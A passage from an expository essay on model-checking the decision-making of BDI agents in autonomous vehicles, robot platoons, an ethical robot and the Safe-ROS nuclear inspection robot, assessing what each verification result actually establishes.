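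PRISM can also give a different result from AJPF on what looks like the same question. In another of Dennis's examples, a robot searches a grid for a person who keeps moving at random. The two could miss each other forever, so "the robot eventually finds the person" is false in LTL, which requires it to hold in every run. PRISM gives it a probability of 1, because the chance that they miss each other forever is zero.

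## Vehicles, robots and the argument for trustworthy autonomy

Dennis and Fisher, with various colleagues, did most of the work of applying MCAPL to vehicles and robots. One or both of them co-wrote each of the studies on vehicle platoons, a driverless taxi, an ethical robot and a nuclear inspection robot. Bordini co-wrote none of these four studies, but they all use the checker he helped design. Fisher, Dennis and Webster thank him, among other collaborators, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), which gives the fullest explanation of why such checking should make autonomous systems trustworthy.

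### From separate decisions to trust

An unmanned aircraft typically has an autopilot that can fly to a given destination, and a decision-maker above it that chooses the destination and responds to faults. Fisher and colleagues propose writing the decision-maker as a separate BDI program. The autopilot works with continuous quantities such as speed and height, but the program usually only has to check whether a value has passed some threshold. Its choices therefore involve a finite number of states, which a model checker can explore. Engineers can analyse the autopilot mathematically and test the hardware in the usual ways.

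The next step is to check the program that will actually run. The programmer works out which percepts it can receive, and AJPF tries them in every combination that the verification environment allows. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe this as "agnostic about how the real world might actually behave". Nobody has to model the weather or the traffic, because a property that passes holds whichever of these combinations the sensors report.

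In exchange, the properties are weaker. An ordinary safety property has the form □ ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □ B ¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, so the guarantee covers the agent's decisions but not their effects.

One of the examples in the 2013 article is a robot that searches for survivors after a disaster. AJPF verified this property:

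□ ( B can_leave → ( B found ∨ B area_empty ) )

Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. It may be wrong, because its sensors may miss a person under rubble. If engineers can show separately that the sensors are accurate and the motors work, then either the robot finds the person or the area really is empty. This approach makes the assumption about the sensors explicit, whereas a detailed model of the world might have hidden it.

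The same approach can find bugs. Nobody can prove that a satellite will never drift off its path, so the group verified that if it detects that it has drifted, it will eventually intend to return. They then tried to verify that it would always get back under suitable conditions, but the check failed because a request for a new position could arrive while the satellite was already correcting its course. The agent would then try to move to two places at once.

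Fisher and colleagues argue for trust by comparing autonomous systems with people. Regulators who certify an aircraft usually assume that a pilot with good information will try to keep it safe, and they don't examine the pilot's intentions further. They could examine the intentions in a BDI program, and tell whether an agent caused danger because its beliefs were wrong or because it went ahead despite knowing of the danger. The group considers it most important to rule out deliberately caused danger.

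The comparison is only partly convincing. Unlike a pilot, a program has no general idea of danger, only the beliefs its programmer gave it. A program with no belief about danger can never knowingly choose it, so it would pass the check. The value of the check therefore depends heavily on who writes the properties and where they come from. For unmanned aircraft, the group took three properties from the British "Rules of the Air", which at least gives those properties a source outside the program. One rule is that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. It became the property that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes its own direction is to the right.

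Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and three colleagues made a related case some years later in *Agent programming in the cognitive era* (2020), responding to predictions that developers would soon train intelligent systems instead of programming them. They argue that BDI languages offer "greater intelligibility and verifiability" than learning a program from data. A user can ask which goal a BDI agent is pursuing and why it chose one plan over another. They say the agent's high-level concepts also make it easier to verify than learned policies, which are often opaque and come without formal guarantees.

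They go further than Fisher and his co-authors by writing of guaranteeing correct behaviour in all circumstances, not only correct decisions. But they acknowledge that BDI languages are limited, since an agent mostly selects from plans that a developer wrote in advance, and current languages don't support generating new ones. This limitation probably explains part of the advantage in verifiability, because a fixed set of plans is much easier to check than one that keeps changing.

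### Joining and leaving a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles in which a professional driver controls the first and the others follow automatically. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues wrote each vehicle's decision-making program, or agent, in Gwendolen. Conventional controllers handle speed and steering. The agent in a following vehicle decides when to ask to join, when to switch the controllers on or off, and when to leave.

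To join the middle of a platoon, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the vehicle that will be behind the newcomer to open a gap of about 17 metres, and accepts the request once the gap is open. The human driver then changes lane, and the newcomer's agent switches on automatic speed control. When the newcomer is less than 20 metres from the vehicle in front, the agent also switches on automatic steering. Finally, the leader tells the vehicle behind to close up to the normal distance of about 5 metres.

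A vehicle must not start to change lane before the leader agrees. For a follower called f3, the group checked this property, given here with shorter names:

□ ( G(f3, join) ∧ ¬B(f3, agreement) ) → □ ¬A(f3, change_lane)

If f3 always has the goal of joining and never believes it has the leader's agreement, it never starts the lane change. This simpler formula should be enough to check the rule, even though it covers only runs in which the agreement never comes. If a vehicle moved too early in a run where the agreement comes later, AJPF would also explore a run that begins the same way but in which the agreement never arrives. The early move would violate the property in that second run, provided the vehicle kept its goal.

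The group also verified that the agent never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front, and never switches off automatic speed control if it never receives permission to leave. Another property they verified is that the agent eventually starts the lane change if it asks to join, is not yet in the right lane and eventually receives the agreement.

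Some of these checks took about 12 hours, for one agent with a simple model of everything around it. Checking a whole platoon this way was infeasible, and AJPF cannot deal with time. Kamali and colleagues therefore built a second model by hand for Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. It contained a leader and three followers and reduced each agent to the messages and commands it receives and sends. They used engineers' estimates of 20 ± 5 seconds for a lane change and 10 ± 5 seconds each for adjusting the gap and closing in. Uppaal took less than 3 seconds to verify the properties, including that a vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after the gap has opened, that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and that leaving takes between 30 and 50.

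These times do not quite fit the estimates. Joining involves opening the gap, changing lane, closing in and reducing the gap, which should take 30 to 70 seconds in total. Leaving should take 20 to 40 seconds. The verified limits would be right if every step took 5 seconds longer than stated, so the text and the model seem to differ. This may be only a slip in the 2016 text, but it shows how much a timing result depends on numbers that people enter by hand.

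The group proved a theorem that connects the two kinds of check. If each agent has its properties in an environment without clocks, and the timed model of the whole platoon has the timing properties, then the full system has both sets of properties. The environment without clocks allows everything that the real one does, and more. For example, a message that arrives within three seconds in the real environment arrives eventually in this one, with no time limit. The proof assumes that the agents' reasoning takes no time and that no property sets a deadline for a belief, such as that a vehicle will believe within five seconds that it has joined.

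The agent code that AJPF checked also controlled the vehicles in a racing simulator, and the group reports tests on outdoor rovers. But the group had to leave two procedures out of the checked code, because AJPF could not verify any property with them included. One keeps the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay, and the other dissolves the platoon if the delay is too serious. This is a significant omission, since a communication failure is just when people would want assurance about the agent's decisions.

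### A taxi and an ethical robot

Two other studies used much simpler worlds. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues programmed a taxi that drives around a grid with fixed obstacles and no lanes or moving traffic. If it cannot avoid a crash, the taxi should hit the obstacle that will damage it least. AJPF verified this for one ride and three obstacles, exploring 25,465 states. The group described the work as the first results of a longer project.

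In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) checked a "consequence engine", a component that simulates the outcome of each action available to a robot and keeps the least harmful ones, putting humans before the robot. They tested the engine with every combination of four possible outcomes for four actions. Using AJPF, they verified that the engine selects an action that will put a human in a hole only if every other action would too.

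Dennis and colleagues also placed the robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two simulated humans who might walk towards it. AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its own target, but could not verify that the humans never fall in. PRISM, using a model exported from AJPF, calculated that the first human never falls and that the second falls with a probability of about 72 percent. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which left the hole between it and the second human. Dennis and colleagues attributed this to the crude grid and the way the robot picks its moves. The second human usually fell even though the engine ranked every action correctly.

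### Safe-ROS

The most recent of these studies has by far the smallest agent. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) designed a safety system for robots that inspect nuclear sites. They used a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini that runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a popular software platform for connecting a robot's components. The robot's navigation software uses unverified probabilistic methods to estimate its position and plan a path. The safety system monitors this software and enforces one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

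The safety system's decision-maker is a Gwendolen agent with a single plan:

`+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;`

A Java environment reads the robot's laser scanner and gives the agent the percept `too_close` if the shortest distance is under 5 centimetres. The agent then performs `stop_moving`, which sends a stop message, and adds the belief `stopped`. A small Python program between the navigation software and the wheels normally passes on speed commands, but after a stop message it replaces them with a command for zero speed.

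AJPF verified this property of the agent:

□ ( B(agilex_agent, too_close) → ◇ B(agilex_agent, stopped) )

Benjumea and colleagues modelled the Python program's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny proved that the model starts with no stop request, records each new request correctly, and sends zero speed whenever a request is in force. Otherwise the model passes commands on unchanged. The proof applies only to the model, so someone still has to check that the Python code matches it.

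The group then tested the whole system in a simulated nuclear waste store, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent stopped the robot so often that the group adjusted the navigation settings, and the agent still had to intervene several times afterwards. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. They do not report the number of runs or the stopping distances. *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026), an outline for a follow-up project, points out that the simulation and the physical tests took place in different environments, which makes it hard to use one set of results to confirm the other.

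### How much the Safe-ROS proof establishes

The verified property is far weaker than the requirement. AJPF cannot express deadlines, so "immediately" has become "eventually", and an agent that took a full minute to react would also pass. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this. A less obvious weakness is that the agent gets the belief `stopped` from its own plan, straight after it sends the message. No sensor has to confirm that the wheels have stopped. If the message got lost or the brakes failed, the agent would still believe the robot had stopped, and the property would still be true.

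The paper's printed code for the verification environment generates only one percept, `stopped`, which it produces at random. If the agent never receives `too_close`, it never has that belief, and the property holds only because its condition never arises. Even an agent with no plans would pass. The code is an excerpt, and the full environment may well supply `too_close` elsewhere, but the paper does not mention a test for this. An easy test would be to try to verify that the agent never believes `too_close`. A counterexample would show that the percept does arrive and that the original result is not vacuous. Even then, the result would establish little more than that a two-step plan runs to completion.

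The Dafny proof also has a gap. In the model, a stop request remains in force until another message cancels it, but according to the paper, the Python program returns to normal driving once it stops receiving stop signals. The proof does not cover that behaviour, so it cannot rule out the robot setting off again too soon.

The laboratory tests therefore support the claim that the robot stops near obstacles better than either proof does. The group presents the system as a proof of concept and admits that a hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job. It hopes to move on to behaviour that a cut-off could not manage, such as returning to a door. Verification would be more useful there, because an agent with several interacting plans can go wrong in ways that are hard to see, as the satellite did.

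### Sensing, timing, probability and learning

The most basic objection is that a correct decision is little use if the beliefs behind it are false. Fisher and colleagues accept this and treat the accuracy of the beliefs as a separate problem for other kinds of analysis. This division is sensible, but the system is only trustworthy if someone does both parts. In Safe-ROS, the second part is still open. Its designers say that their method "raises questions about sensor validity and translation correctness", where translation means turning sensor data into beliefs. Safe-ROS does this with just a threshold comparison, but in other robots the translation could be a large piece of software.

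The platooning study shows that a second tool can check timing, but this requires a hand-built model and relies on estimates that may be wrong. Benjumea and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Safe-ROS as future work. Their model would need to include the delays in the scanner, the messages and the wheels, since a robot 5 centimetres from an obstacle has very little room to stop.

Probability is harder to separate from the agent's choices. AJPF treats a one-in-a-million sensor error the same as a common one, which is suitably cautious when the aim is to show that something never happens. But in many situations every option carries some risk, and an agent that avoided all risk could do nothing. Fisher and colleagues therefore wanted to verify that an agent never picks an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the others. They named probability as the most pressing topic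 for future work. The export to PRISM, used in the ethical robot study, partly addresses this, but it needs realistic probabilities as input.

Learned components pose the greatest difficulty because AJPF cannot usefully check an image classifier or a path planner. Bordini and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which an agent learns some behaviours while developers program others, perhaps those "with a supervisory or high-level decision making role". Safe-ROS has this structure, with a verified agent supervising unverified navigation software. The supervisor only has to detect danger and be able to override the software's commands, regardless of how the software produces them.

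This is the most promising reply, but it works only under three conditions. First, the supervisor must be able to detect the danger independently. In the Safe-ROS prototype, it shares a laser scanner and a computer with the navigation software, so a faulty scanner could give both wrong data. The designers intend to separate the two systems eventually. Second, there must be a safe action to fall back on, and the designers point out that stopping may not be safe if the robot is in a hazardous place. Third, someone must be able to write down the safety rule. The designers consider this often feasible in nuclear work, where operations are tightly constrained, but not always elsewhere.

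Supervision also does not help when the learning happens inside the agent. Bordini and colleagues discuss agents that learn which plan to select, and accept that such an agent may learn the wrong behaviour. A checker could treat the learned choice as random and explore every plan the agent might select. Any property that passed would hold whatever the agent learned, but useful properties would often fail, because some would depend on the agent having learned well. An agent that invents new plans is even harder to check, because the plans don't exist yet. In 2013, Fisher and his co-authors had left planning and learning for later work.

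So far, the evidence comes from simulators, rovers and a laboratory. Before a nuclear site could use Safe-ROS, its operator or the regulator would have to accept MCAPL and Dafny as verification tools.
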